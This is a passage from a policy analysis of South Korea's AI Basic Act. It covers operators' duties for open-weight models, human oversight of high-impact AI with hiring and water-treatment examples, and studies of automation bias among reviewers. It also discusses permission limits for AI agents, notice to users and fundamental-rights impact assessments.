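Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, for anyone to download from sites such as Hugging Face. Park argues that these developers cannot meet the requirements to give utilization operators risk records, information and training, because they often do not know who those operators are.

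The duties guideline includes advice on open models for each measure, mostly for businesses that use them. These businesses should record which model and version they use, check the files for malicious code and run their own tests, because published benchmark scores may not reflect how the model performs in their service. They should also plan how to replace the model quickly and warn users of known limits, such as weak Korean. This advice is useful, but it does not cover how the original developer can reach people it does not know.

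Much of the difficulty disappears when another business builds a general-purpose model into a high-impact system, because that business then becomes the development operator. If a Korean startup turns an open language model into a hiring tool, the startup has the developer's duties and knows who its customers are.

Park's objection remains strong for open models made specifically for a listed use, such as scoring borrowers. Their developers could publish test results, known risks and instructions alongside the weights, which would probably satisfy the items on information, since the guideline mostly calls for efforts. But they could not train every downloader's staff or ensure that anyone installed a corrected version. The ministry could settle this by stating in its revised guideline that public documentation is enough when a developer has no contact with the businesses using its model.

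## Human management and oversight

Article 34(1)(4) requires operators to assign people to manage and oversee high-impact AI. It does not specify how many people they must assign, what those people need to know, or whether they must approve each decision or only step in when something goes wrong. Because the operator must publish the overseer's name, at least one identifiable person must have the job.

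In the duties guideline's FAQ, the ministry lets operators choose constant or occasional intervention according to the risk, so the person overseeing the system does not have to watch it day and night. Operators can give the job to existing staff instead of hiring AI safety specialists. The ministry cares more about whether the overseer has clear authority to step in immediately and clear criteria for doing so.

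### The four oversight items

Article 7 of the ministerial notice covers development and operation separately. During development, operators should set standards for when a person can intervene, and provide a way, such as an emergency stop, to immediately halt the AI or change what it is doing. Once the system is in use, they should inspect it regularly for errors and declining performance, and train people to understand what it can do.

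The guideline applies all four items to both kinds of operator but often gives them different tasks. Its self-check list shows what the ministry would probably accept as proof.

| Item | Development operator | Utilization operator | Evidence on the self-check list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards for intervention | Design the system so that people can spot abnormal results and step in | Have the authority and tools to pause or correct the system | Automatic alerts that request human review; power to pause, restart or disable functions; logs for analysing odd behaviour |
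| Means of intervention | Provide error detection and a way for people to correct results | Same | A way for a person to take control and restore the system |
| Regular inspections | Plan and carry out inspections | Same | An inspector, a schedule, and a procedure or checklist for problems |
| Education and training | Train utilization operators to run the system | Make efforts to teach users about its limits and errors | Training or information that the operator has provided |

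#### When a person steps in

A standard for intervention is a condition under which a person intervenes. The guideline's blank form includes three examples: an image recognition system has 85 percent confidence in a result when the operator requires 95 percent; a model outputs that it cannot decide from the data it has; or a system is about to carry out a financial transaction of 1 billion won or more (about $670,000).

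In the large-transaction example, a person checks and approves the transaction before it goes ahead, which is real oversight. The response to the uncertain image is weaker because staff adjust the system's sensitivity or threshold by hand, and lowering the threshold from 95 to 80 percent would stop the alert without anyone looking at the image. An operator should therefore require staff to examine the case before they change the setting.

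Large language models can fail in too many ways for such a short list to cover. The guideline suggests starting with a broad standard, such as harm to people or society, and then specifying what counts as harm in the particular service. A business that builds on an open model may not be able to see the model's internal confidence scores, so it should base its standards on the model's outputs.

#### How a person steps in

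The notice gives an emergency stop as an example of how people can intervene. Under the guideline, operators only "may consider" such a function, but they are expected to detect errors and let people correct the results. Baker Botts described the September 2025 draft as also covering rollback (returning to an earlier version) and training on whom to alert about problems, but the final article mentions neither.

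The guideline's example comes from the NHS Business Services Authority, which handles prescriptions and other paperwork for Britain's health service. Its system extracts text from about 54 million paper prescriptions and other documents a month. When the software's confidence falls below a set level, a person checks the document and can correct it. This saves a great deal of work, but mistakes with high confidence scores, such as a misread dose, would go unchecked.

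#### Inspections and training

Inspections are meant to catch slower problems. The blank form suggests a monthly check for drift, which happens when new data differs from the training data and the model's performance changes. It also suggests a quarterly security check and an immediate check whenever the monitoring system detects strange inputs or outputs. The operator can choose other intervals.

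Developers must give utilization operators the knowledge or training they need to run the system, and should try to explain common errors and how to respond. Utilization operators then try to teach users about the system's limits. The guideline's example for this item is Genesis Lab, a Korean company that sells AI video interviews. It regularly surveys job applicants and corporate recruiters about its product, which may improve the product but doesn't teach recruiters how to recognise a bad score.

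#### Evidence of oversight

An operator records its standards, inspections and training in its safety and trust document. A reseller needs its own records, because the provision that lets it rely on a developer's work does not cover oversight.

The self-check list accepts "yes", "no" or "not applicable". A vendor can therefore answer truthfully that it has the power to pause a system, even if nobody has ever tried to do so. Better evidence would include the time of each alert, who responded, how long they took and what they changed.

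### Approving decisions and watching the system

The guideline uses three terms, taken from an international technical standard and a World Economic Forum guide, to describe how a person can be involved in an AI's decisions.

- **Human-in-the-loop:** the AI assists and a person makes the decision, as when a doctor uses software to help with a diagnosis.
- **Human-over-the-loop:** the AI makes decisions while a person monitors them and can intervene, as with a driver using satellite navigation. Park calls this "human-on-the-loop".
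- **Human-out-of-the-loop:** the AI decides alone, as when an online shop recommends products.

The choice between forms of oversight depends on how serious and frequent the possible harm is. The guideline does not assign a form to any of the ten high-impact areas. Human review usually takes a system out of the high-impact class, so many high-impact systems will have nobody approving each decision. Their operators will mostly need to organise monitoring.

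To choose a kind of oversight, an operator needs to know how many decisions the system makes and how long a person has to correct one, as well as how severe and frequent the harm could be. A hiring tool and a water-treatment controller can both do serious harm, but they need different kinds of oversight.

#### A hiring tool

In the earlier example, the employer's tool eliminates 900 of 1,000 applicants. If a recruiter spends two minutes on each rejected application before approving the decision, the work takes 30 hours. That is expensive but possible, and the applicants lose little by waiting a few more days.

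The employer could instead check a random tenth of the rejections, which would take three hours. If the tool has wrongly rejected 45 people, the sample should contain four or five of them. The recruiter would learn that the tool has a problem, but about 40 applicants would remain wrongly rejected unless the employer reviewed the remaining files.

Monitoring can also reveal patterns that nobody would notice in a single file, such as a lower pass rate for women over 40. The best arrangement for hiring is therefore to have a person approve each rejection and to compare pass rates between groups regularly.

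#### A water-treatment controller

A controller that adjusts the chlorine dose every minute makes 1,440 decisions a day. An engineer asked to approve each one would soon do so without thinking. It makes more sense for the engineer to watch the chlorine level and take over if it leaves a safe range.

The alarm should use a separate sensor from the controller's. If both rely on a sensor that reads chlorine levels too low, the controller will add more chlorine and the engineer's screen will show nothing unusual. The stop function should switch the plant to manual control or a fixed safe dose, because turning off the chlorine pump could send untreated water to homes.

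The engineer must also have enough time to respond. If treated water spends two hours in a tank before it leaves the plant, an alarm after ten minutes leaves time to test the water and close a valve, but an alarm after three hours is too late. Regular inspections should therefore include rehearsals in which the operator times how long staff take to respond to a false sensor reading.

The guideline's items suit the water controller better than the hiring tool because they depend on people recognising when a system leaves its normal state. An unfair rejection often looks like any other rejection, whereas a chlorine reading can be plainly abnormal.

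### The ministry's worked example for hiring

The weakness is clear in the guideline's model document, a completed form for a fictional product called AI-Career. AI-Career reviews CVs, analyses video interviews and makes the final hiring decision automatically. The form lists three conditions for human intervention.

| Condition | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The result has a confidence of 0.62 and the threshold is 0.80 | Show a low-confidence warning and the score |
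| No supporting evidence | The system cannot find a sentence in the applicant's answers to support its assessment | Leave out the evidence and send staff an error message |
| Large differences between groups | The gap in pass rates by sex or age exceeds a set limit | Review all the results for the affected group and adjust the model's criteria |

Only the last response involves a person reconsidering decisions. A warning alerts the employer to a doubtful result but does not stop the system from rejecting the applicant. Elsewhere, the form lists an "automatic stop" for persistent bias, but the description covers only a notice prompting the user to look again.

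The form also contradicts itself. AI-Career makes the final decision, but its user guide prohibits employers from rejecting someone based solely on its output. An employer that follows the guide has to add a human decision that the product's design omits. A vendor copying this form should remove the automatic rejection or require a recruiter to confirm it.

The inspection schedule is more useful. In the example, the vendor compares results by sex, age and race every month, which is especially important because 65 percent of the people in the training data are men. It also tests its error alerts every quarter. The customer's recruiters get training when they start using the product, and later sessions cover errors and applicants' objections.

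### Oversight by absent vendors

Most oversight happens where an AI system is used, but the Act places the oversight duty on the businesses that supply the system. For example, a recruiter who could question a ranking and an engineer who could take over a pump both work for the suppliers' customers, which have no operator duties as the ministry interprets the Act.

Park argues that developers usually have no contact with users or affected persons and no practical way to intervene, unless they run the system themselves. Resellers are in a similar position and are often startups with few staff. A small company that has sold the same tool to 50 employers cannot put a reviewer at each one.

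The objection is strongest for software that runs on a customer's own equipment. But a vendor that runs its product as an online service, as AI-Career's vendor does, can pause a faulty model for every customer at once. If its contracts allow it to analyse the results, it may also notice a bias too faint to see in one employer's data. It still knows too little about each job to decide whether a particular applicant deserved an interview.

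A contract can fill part of the gap by requiring the customer to appoint trained reviewers, keep a log and report suspicious results. But a large employer can refuse those terms, and the vendor may need the sale too much to insist on them.

CCIA asked the ministry in 2025 to define users as those who ultimately receive an AI product, excluding businesses that build AI into their own services. This definition would clarify whether some service companies count as users, but it would not extend the oversight duties to an employer using a hiring tool, because the employer is the tool's final recipient.

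#### How the EU divides the work

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* compares the Korean oversight duty with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to design systems that people can oversee. The two duties look similar in a list of requirements, but Article 26 of the EU Act also requires deployers to oversee the systems.

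Under Article 14, the provider builds some oversight measures into the product and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. For certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

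Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

| Task | Korea, as the ministry reads the Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Build alerts and controls | Mainly the development operator | Provider |
| Assign people to oversee the system in use | Both kinds of operator | Deployer |
| Make sure those people are trained | Development operators train utilization operators, which try to train users | Deployer |
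| Act on signs of danger | Utilization operator must be able to pause the system | Deployer must suspend use and inform the provider |

The duties guideline cites several parts of Article 14 as sources for its oversight items. One is the paragraph on measures for deployers to carry out, although the ministry reads the Korean Act as placing no such duty on deployers. The guideline leaves out the paragraphs on automation bias and on disregarding or reversing a result, and it does not cite Article 26 for oversight.

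The EU's division of duties is better for the hiring tool because it gives a duty to the employer, which has the files, knows the job and controls the recruiters' time. But it is untested, since these rules do not apply yet, and it cannot guarantee that reviewers will notice mistakes, even if the right organisation employs them.

#### Park's proposed division

Park would match the form of oversight to the type of harm. He prefers a person in the loop for AI that affects people's rights, such as hiring and lending tools, and would give the oversight duty to the deployer, which carries out the final decision. He prefers a person on the loop for AI that affects physical safety, such as water and energy systems, and would give the duty to the developer, which could act in an emergency.

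The first half of this proposal fits the hiring example well, but the second half is less convincing for the water plant. The plant's engineers can test the water and close valves, while a developer in another city might have only the sensor readings. Giving the developer remote control would also give hackers another way into the plant. The developer should build the alarm and help with faults, but the plant's staff should be mainly responsible for responding.

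Some systems also fall between his two groups. Software that reads scans affects patients' safety, but a doctor has time to check each result before treatment. The time available to correct an error is therefore a better guide to the form of oversight than whether the AI threatens safety or rights.

This division is hard to reconcile with Park's view that sector laws should handle most risks that arise in use. His amendments would remove real-time human oversight from the Act and keep only the duty to build in functions that enable oversight in safety-critical uses. An employer would then have to keep a recruiter in the loop only if another law required it.

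### How well reviewers catch AI errors

Human oversight helps only if people notice mistakes and act on them. Three experiments published in 2025 tested whether people do this in hiring, lending and medicine, all of which the Act lists as high-impact areas. All three experiments took place outside Korea and used simulated cases, so their figures are not estimates of error rates in Korean workplaces.

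#### Hiring and lending professionals

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni, Charisi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment conducted with the European Commission's research service. In the experiment, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some received advice from a system designed to be fair, others from a generic system that discriminated.

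The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, though the participants' own biases still affected them. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The interviews also showed a need for guidance on when to override the AI.

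This result is especially relevant to the Act because the participants did this kind of work professionally. It suggests that making the AI fairer can help applicants more than having a professional check a biased one.

#### Biased advice on CVs

Wilson, Sim, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2025) ran a more detailed hiring test in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asking 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations with the help of simulated AI recommendations. The researchers controlled the quality of the CVs and signalled race through names and group memberships, so a preference for one race would come from the AI or the participant, not from better qualifications.

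Without AI recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, in up to 90 percent of cases. Some remained vulnerable to the bias even when they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant.

Participants who took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before looking at the CVs were 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit common stereotypes. This improvement was modest compared with the effect of the biased advice.

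#### Doctors with AI training

Qazi, Ali, Khawaja and colleagues (2025) tested whether training protects reviewers from automation bias. Their paper, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to assess a model's output critically.

Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. Half the doctors received correct advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The average diagnostic score was 84.9 percent with correct advice and 73.3 percent with the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

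The trial is good evidence that doctors with 20 hours of training can still be misled by AI advice that is wrong but sounds confident, and few vendors would give a recruiter that much training. However, the trial is small, and it compares good advice with bad advice, so it cannot show whether doctors would do better without AI. It also does not show that training is useless, because every participant had received it.

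### Which failures the guideline addresses

Regular inspection is the guideline's best safeguard against biased advice from hiring and lending tools. A monthly comparison of pass rates can reveal that a tool favours one group, which a recruiter cannot see from a single CV. However, this comparison appears only in the worked example, and the notice refers more generally to errors and declining performance. A tool that has discriminated at the same rate since launch shows no decline, so operators should compare results across groups from the start.

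Low-confidence alerts are much less helpful. They can direct attention to uncertain cases, but a system's biased or mistaken advice may still have a high confidence score. Reviewers who learn to concentrate on the alerts may examine the other results even less carefully.

The training item addresses part of the problem seen in the medical trial, because people need to know how an AI fails before they can look for those failures. But the guideline has no test of whether the training works, so an attendance list would satisfy the self-check even if nobody's judgment had improved. And utilization operators only need to make efforts to train the users who will often be the reviewers.

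The guideline does not address the pressures that the European interviews revealed. Its standards for intervention deal mainly with abnormal behaviour, so they are of little help to a recruiter faced with a plausible recommendation that seems unfair. No item ensures that the customer's reviewers have enough time to read each file or are protected from a manager who wants faster decisions. The vendor cannot control either, which is another reason to place duties on the employer.

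Operators could measure oversight directly. Airport security services insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to check whether screeners notice them. A bank could similarly add 20 fictional loan files with wrong recommendations to a batch of 500. If its staff caught only eight, the bank would know that their review missed more than half of these errors. The vendor could build this function into the product and share the results during regular inspections.

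The bank would need to keep the fictional files out of its real lending decisions, and staff should know that such tests take place. The notice does not prevent the tests, and the ministry could add them to the guideline without an amendment to the Act.

### Overseeing AI agents

AI agents make oversight harder because they carry out tasks in several steps, often using other software. A recruitment agent might read applications, choose candidates, send rejections and book interviews within minutes. A recruiter who checks the work that evening could cancel an interview, but it would be too late to stop the rejection emails.

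Jeong Jun-hwa, the National Assembly researcher, told the November seminar that checking an AI agent's actions afterwards can come too late, while approving every step defeats the purpose of using an agent. Jeong proposed deciding in advance which tasks need a person's approval and which the agent can handle alone, 김 reported.

The employer could let the recruitment agent sort files and draft emails freely, but require approval before it rejects anyone. The water plant could let its agent write reports and book maintenance, but not change the permitted chlorine range. In both cases, the agent acts freely only when a person can undo the action before it harms someone.

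The guideline's rule for transactions of 1 billion won is a simple version of this approach. An agent could accidentally bypass it by making eleven payments of 100 million won each, so the operator should limit the total amount paid as well as the size of each payment. The operator should also consider combinations of actions, because an agent allowed to read personal files and send emails could leak data even if each permission seems harmless.

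Jeong also wanted records that would let investigators reconstruct an accident, because an agent can make several decisions in a short time and the final result may not show which step went wrong. The guideline already suggests logs and a history of the model's outputs. For an agent, the log should also cover each tool it used, the permission it relied on and any approval it received.

A bill by Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and other lawmakers would write part of this into the Act. 안 reports that the bill, introduced on 25 June 2026, would require operators to set the limits of an agent's permissions in advance and to manage security risks and malfunctions that arise when the agent connects to outside systems. The permission limits would address a gap in Article 7 of the notice, which covers stopping an AI but not deciding beforehand what it may do.

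The bill's effect would depend on who counts as an operator. A vendor can set safe default permissions, but the employer may later connect the agent to its email and personnel records. If the employer counts only as a user, the party that grants the most dangerous permissions might have no duty to limit them. A separate bill by Chae Hyun-il would require public bodies to review security and control access to their systems when they use AI, but it would not cover private employers.

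Jeong advised lawmakers to assess the social and economic effects of any new rule on agents before passing it. By 7 August, neither bill had become law. Of the nine amendments 안 counted, seven were with the science and ICT committee and two were open for public comment.

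## Telling users and assessing effects on fundamental rights

A loan applicant who doesn't know that an AI scored them cannot question the score. Two provisions of the Act could help. Article 31(1) requires operators to tell users, but not anyone else, in advance that a product runs on high-impact AI. Under Article 35, operators should try to assess the product's effects on fundamental rights before they provide it. This assessment covers everyone's rights, but operators face no penalty for skipping it.

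### What operators must tell users

Article 31(1) requires any operator that intends to provide a product or service using high-impact or generative AI to notify users in advance that it uses such AI. An operator that fails to do so can be fined. A one-sentence notice is enough, and it need not explain what the AI decides, how often it is wrong or how to object. Under the duties guideline, however, utilization operators should tell users some of this.

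According to Park, the ministry gives this duty to utilization operators. In a note on the ministry's transparency guideline, Shin & Kim likewise place it on the operator that delivers the product to the end user. In the hiring example, Company B, the reseller, must therefore tell Company C, the employer. Company A, the developer, would have to tell employers itself if it sold the tool to them directly.

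Article 23(1) of the decree accepts several forms of notice:

- a contract or terms of use
- a user manual
- packaging
- a display on the screen
- a notice on the premises

The September 2025 draft of the decree also had exceptions for internal business use and for generative results that people can clearly identify, according to Digital Policy Alert. The exception for identifiable results has little relevance to high-impact AI. People can usually tell when they are talking to a chatbot, but a loan refusal letter looks the same whether a person or a model made the decision.

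The internal-use exception could do more harm. Even if a court decided that a bank that builds its own scoring model is an operator, the bank could still argue that it uses the model only internally, since its staff run it and customers never see it. A narrower reading would limit the exception to work that affects nobody outside the company, such as sorting the bank's own files. That reading fits the Act's aims better, because a system that decides who gets a loan mainly affects people outside the bank.

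This notice concerns the product and is separate from the labels that Article 31 requires on individual AI-generated outputs. A tool that produces only a credit score needs a notice but no label. A vendor that adds a language model to write refusal letters must also label the letters.

### A patient, a loan applicant and a rail passenger

Under the ministry's interpretation, a hospital, bank or railway company that buys high-impact AI from a vendor is a user, and the people it serves are affected persons.

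| Person affected | AI system | Who gives notice | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Decides which emergency patients doctors see first | Vendor | Hospital |
| Loan applicant | Automatically refuses applicants with low scores | Vendor | Bank |
| Rail passenger | Controls the signals | Vendor | Railway company |

Article 31 does not entitle the patient, applicant or passenger to any notice. The hospital, bank and railway company may choose to tell them, but the Act does not require it.

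The three customers gain little from the notice. A hospital that has spent months choosing an AI system already knows that it bought one, so a contract clause stating this adds nothing. Park argues more generally that notice has little value where users already know about the AI.

Jang Yeo-kyung of the Institute for Digital Rights, one of the civil society groups that campaigned on the Act, thinks the Act's biggest problem is that it exempts hospitals and companies that use AI. In an interview by Kim Seong-i (2026), *'영향받는 자'의 권리*, Jang argued that the law should give rights to the people AI affects, such as patients assessed by a cancer diagnosis tool. These would include a right to an explanation of the algorithm.

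#### Who would benefit from being told

Notice would help the loan applicant most. Yoon & Yang note that since March 2024, people have been able to refuse certain fully automated decisions or ask for an explanation, but an applicant who thinks a loan officer made the decision has no reason to use that right. Notice could also help the patient, who could ask a nurse to look again if the wait seems too long.

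A notice is less useful to rail passengers, because they cannot inspect the signalling system themselves and a sign on the platform would not make the train safer. Passengers depend on the vendor and the railway company to test the system properly.

The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. Once its notice duty for deployers applies, a European bank would have to tell the loan applicant about its use of AI, but a railway company would not have to tell passengers about the AI in its signals. Park describes the Korean notice duty as considerably broader than the EU's. It does cover more systems, since it extends to all high-impact and generative AI, but it does not require notice to the loan applicant, as the EU's does.

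#### When an affected person is also a user

A person who receives an AI service directly is a user and must get the notice. Someone who lets a health app adjust their insulin doses is both a user and an affected person. A passenger in a Level 4 taxi may also be a user, because the car's AI serves the passenger directly. If so, a notice on the door would be a sensible way to comply.

A notice about one AI system can also leave users unaware of another. If a bank's customers apply for loans through a chatbot, the bank must tell them that the chatbot runs on generative AI. The bank does not have to mention that a separate model, bought from a vendor, will score the application. Customers might reasonably conclude that the AI only helps them fill in the form.

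Human review further narrows the duty to notify. If doctors check the results of scan-reading software, its vendor usually doesn't have to notify even the hospital, unless the software also uses generative AI, for example to write reports. Even then, the notice might not cover the program that looks for tumours.

### Whether general disclosure counts as advance notice

Park doubts that all the forms of notice in the decree satisfy the Act. Article 31(1) requires the operator to notify the user in advance, but he thinks the decree turned this into a general duty to disclose information. An operator can make information available without ensuring that any particular user receives it, or receives it in time.

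| Form | When the user is likely to see it |
|---|---|
| Contract or terms of use | Before agreeing, if the user reads them |
| Packaging | Before buying in a shop, but after delivery when buying online |
| Manual | Usually after buying |
| Screen display | On opening the service |
| Notice on the premises | On arrival |

The manual is the weakest of these. The duty applies to an operator that "intends to provide" a product, which suggests that notice should come before the user receives it, but a manual inside a sealed box arrives with the product. A contract is much safer, especially between businesses, because the customer can read it before agreeing to buy.

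The ministry has a reasonable legal defence. Article 31(4) leaves the details of advance notice to the decree, so the government had the power to decide which forms count, but not to remove the requirement that notice come in advance. As Shin & Kim summarise it, the guideline partly respects that limit, since an operator that posts a notice on its premises should put it where people can clearly recognise it before they use the service.

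The ministry gave more general reasons in public. When it announced the formal draft decree in November 2025, it said the rules, including those on transparency, would reduce companies' risks and make the system more predictable, Asia Business Daily reported. A fixed list of accepted forms of notice does that. For example, an online service with a million users can add a line to its terms of use far more easily than it can prove that each user received a message.

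That convenience matters less for high-impact AI, where the user is often a hospital or bank with a negotiated contract. A vendor can easily put the notice in the contract and repeat it on the screen, and would then comply even if a court agreed with Park.

### The duty to try to assess effects on rights

Unlike the notice, the assessment under Article 35(1) should cover patients, loan applicants and passengers. But the operator need only "endeavor" to carry it out. Park confirms that the ministry cannot issue a corrective order or impose a fine if the operator does not.

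The ministry's impact assessment guideline is inconsistent about how strong the duty is. One passage recommends that operators make efforts to carry out an assessment, while another states that they must make those efforts. The guideline also encourages every AI operator to assess its products voluntarily, even if they are not high-impact, on the grounds that this builds trust and helps companies sell abroad.

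#### Who assesses, and when

The guideline gives the assessment to utilization operators and illustrates this with software that marks pupils' foreign-language essays. One company supplies the underlying model, and another builds the marking service and sells it to schools. The second company should carry out the assessment. The schools and teachers are users, but the assessment should focus on the pupils' rights.

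The operator can do the assessment itself or hire a specialist. It should finish the assessment before launching a new product, and the guideline recommends repeating it if the product's main functions, the people affected or the rights at stake change significantly. Operators decide for themselves whether products already on sale when the Act took effect need an assessment.

An operator can use evidence from other assessments, including the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment and work done under the international standards ISO/IEC 42001 and 42005. The ministry has not yet set the exact conditions, so a foreign assessment may not fully replace the Korean one.

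#### What the assessment should contain

The guideline came out on the day the Act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert, but it reproduces Article 28 of the decree in its draft form. That draft requires an assessment to cover seven matters:

- the people or groups whose life, safety or rights the AI may affect
- the types of fundamental rights involved
- the nature and extent of the social and economic effects on those rights
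- how people use the AI
- the indicators used and how the assessor reached the results
- how to prevent or reduce harm and make good any losses
- a plan for any improvements needed

According to DLA Piper, the government amended the decree on 20 July 2026, so operators should check the current text before copying this list into a template.

The guideline turns the list into a procedure. The assessor first describes the product, including how often people will use it and whether they can refuse its results. The assessor then describes factually how the AI collects data, analyses it, makes decisions and responds to feedback. The assessor imagines what could go wrong only after these two steps. The guideline encourages the assessor to include unlikely scenarios at this point, because a later step judges how realistic they are.

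In one example, a hospital AI system prioritises emergency patients. It was trained on biased medical records and factors in homelessness when judging urgency. It might therefore steer a homeless patient towards an alcohol programme and delay the treatment the patient needs. The assessor lists the patient as directly affected, and relatives, emergency staff and other vulnerable patients as indirectly affected. The rights at stake are the right to life and the right to control one's personal information.

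This exercise is better than a general checklist because the operator has to link a specific feature of the model to a specific harm. A loan vendor could do the same with postcodes. If applicants from poorer districts receive lower scores even when they repay reliably, the postcode may be a proxy for income or family background, and the right to equality is at stake.

#### Judging one's own product

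The operator also decides how likely each scenario is and which ones deserve further attention. It may ask lawyers or other outside experts for help, but nobody has to check its answers. A vendor that considers unfair refusals unlikely can drop that scenario and still complete the form.

Jang wants people affected by AI to take part in assessments. She also argues that the National Human Rights Commission must be involved, because the ministry approaches AI from an industrial point of view. Participation would make it harder to dismiss an inconvenient scenario, such as low credit scores for seasonal workers. But it would also take time and money, and the guideline already relies on advice from the Korea Information Society Development Institute to help small companies with the present procedure.

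Protecting human dignity is one of the assessment's stated purposes, yet the guideline oddly calls it meaningless to list dignity among the affected rights, because in constitutional law dignity only supplements more specific rights. This classification is legally defensible, but it could lead an assessor to overlook harms that don't fit the guideline's other categories, such as when a video interview humiliates applicants without rejecting them unfairly.

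### Vulnerable groups

The sentence in Article 35(1) on groups vulnerable with respect to AI is mandatory, but it applies only if the operator carries out an assessment. DLA Piper lists stronger protection for these groups in impact assessments among the changes in the January 2026 amendment. The ministry's guideline quotes Article 35 without this sentence, so an operator that relies on the guideline alone could miss it.

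Shin & Kim explain that the Act defines these groups as people who have difficulty using AI products and services. The draft decree of May 2026 extended the definition to groups with little access to expensive, powerful AI, to prevent social gaps from widening. This definition makes sense for subsidies and training but is less suitable for assessing harm. A young software engineer who uses AI all day may still receive an unfair credit score because of a short borrowing history, while a farmer who never uses AI may have no trouble with the same model.

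The definition is almost too broad to help with a hiring tool, because the draft list includes jobseekers, who are most of the people the tool will score. An assessor still has to work out which applicants face a particular risk, such as women whose career breaks make them look inexperienced. Operators would do better to treat the official list as a minimum and add groups for which their own tests show higher error rates.

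### Preference in public purchasing

Article 35(2) gives vendors a commercial reason to carry out an assessment. State agencies, local governments and other public institutions that intend to use products or services with high-impact AI must give priority consideration to those that have been assessed. Chambers's English summary describes a stronger duty, to prioritise assessed products. In Park's translation, agencies must consider an assessed product first but can still buy another.

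The preference in Article 35(2) depends on whether the vendor did an assessment, regardless of the result. Suppose two companies offer a city a system that decides benefit claims. One has assessed its product and found a serious risk of refusing disabled claimants, while the other has done no assessment. The article favours the first company, which at least encourages vendors to look for problems. But the city should read the assessment and ask what the vendor has fixed, because the article does not require the product to meet any standard.

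A vendor that sells only to private employers or banks gains nothing from this preference, so the incentive is weakest in hiring and lending. It is stronger for companies that supply public hospitals, schools or welfare offices.

This preference is separate from the July 2026 rule that favours AI products in public purchasing. That rule promotes AI in general, and Shin & Kim report that the draft decree created a procedure to confirm which products qualify. Article 35(2) applies once an agency intends to use high-impact AI, and it favours products that their makers have assessed for effects on rights.

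### Assessing uses the vendor cannot see

Park objects to Article 35 mainly because vendors have to imagine how customers will use their products. For example, the guideline's form includes questions about how often people will use the system and whether they can reject its results. A vendor of loan software may not know either answer before its first sale.

The EU requires some deployers to carry out its equivalent assessment, and Park notes that the US government assigns the task to federal agencies. These organisations know who their patients, applicants or claimants are. The EU's duty covers only public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. As an ordinary private employer, Company C would not have to assess its hiring tool in the EU either.

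A vendor's assessment has some value because the vendor knows what data it used and can test whether the model gives women lower scores than men with the same qualifications. An employer may lack the technical skill or access to run that test. But only the employer can find out whether its recruiters follow the score without reading the applications.

The guideline offers a starting point for better dividing the assessment between vendor and customer. It separates rights that AI technology tends to affect in general, such as privacy and equality, from rights that depend on the particular product or service, such as the right to life in a hospital. A vendor could assess the first group thoroughly before launch and the second provisionally. The customer could then complete the second assessment for its own workplace. As the Act stands, the vendor would need a contract to secure the customer's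 help.

### The law on AI in public bodies

A separate law brings some of these responsibilities closer to the organisations that use AI, but only in the public sector. The Act on the Promotion of AI and Data-Based Administration took effect on 28 August 2026. It expands an older law on government data and is administered by the Ministry of the Interior and Safety. Kang Seong-jeon (2026) reported in the newspaper Electronic Times (*행안부, 공공 AI법 이행 속도*) that the law covers shared AI infrastructure, training, data, ethical standards and impact assessments.

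The interior ministry has already made rules for an annual public list of AI services. The rules apply to 1,091 bodies, including central ministries, local governments, education offices and public institutions. Each must report the services it has developed, bought or subscribed to. The first list is due in December 2026 and will name the AI models and describe how the bodies introduced and run them.

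That improves on Article 31 for people claiming benefits. Under the AI Basic Act, a welfare office that buys an AI system is a user and does not have to tell claimants about it. Under the new rules, the system should appear on a public list. But claimants cannot learn from the list whether AI affected their own case, and few people are likely to consult it before they apply.

When Kang wrote in November 2026, the interior ministry was still preparing the impact assessments, so none had begun. If public bodies assess the systems they use, they will avoid much of the guesswork that Park criticises. A welfare office can count how many claims its staff reopen and ask refused claimants what went wrong, but a vendor can do neither before its first sale. The new law is also close to Park's proposal to start with public bodies.

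### A bill on rights in public services

Neither law gives a welfare claimant a general right to have a person reconsider an AI's decision. A bill introduced on 2 September 2026 would create one. Kim Mi-jeong (2026), in *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의*, reported for ZDNet Korea that 12 lawmakers, including Cha Ji-ho of the Democratic Party, had proposed a special law on public services and people's rights concerning AI.

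The bill would give everyone the right to demand an explanation of an AI's judgment, to object to that judgment and to have it reviewed. It would also guarantee access to basic AI services, protection of personal information and the right to seek a remedy for harm. A new subcommittee would investigate violations and could order corrections, giving these rights an enforcement body that Article 35 lacks.

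The bill would fill a gap in the existing privacy law. The text quoted by Chambers excludes automatic decisions by administrative authorities from that law's rights over fully automated decisions. A person denied a benefit by a computer may therefore have weaker rights under the privacy law than a person denied a loan by one.

How far the bill would reach into private business is less clear. It covers AI in medicine, education, finance, work, welfare and disaster safety, but its sponsors present it as a law on public services. That description easily fits a patient at a public hospital but may not fit an applicant at a commercial bank.

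Kim's list of rights does not include advance notice. A claimant who does not know that AI was involved is unlikely to demand an explanation of its judgment, however strong the right to one. Lawmakers could solve this by requiring the public body to state in its decision letter that AI was used, the reasons for the decision, and how to request a review.

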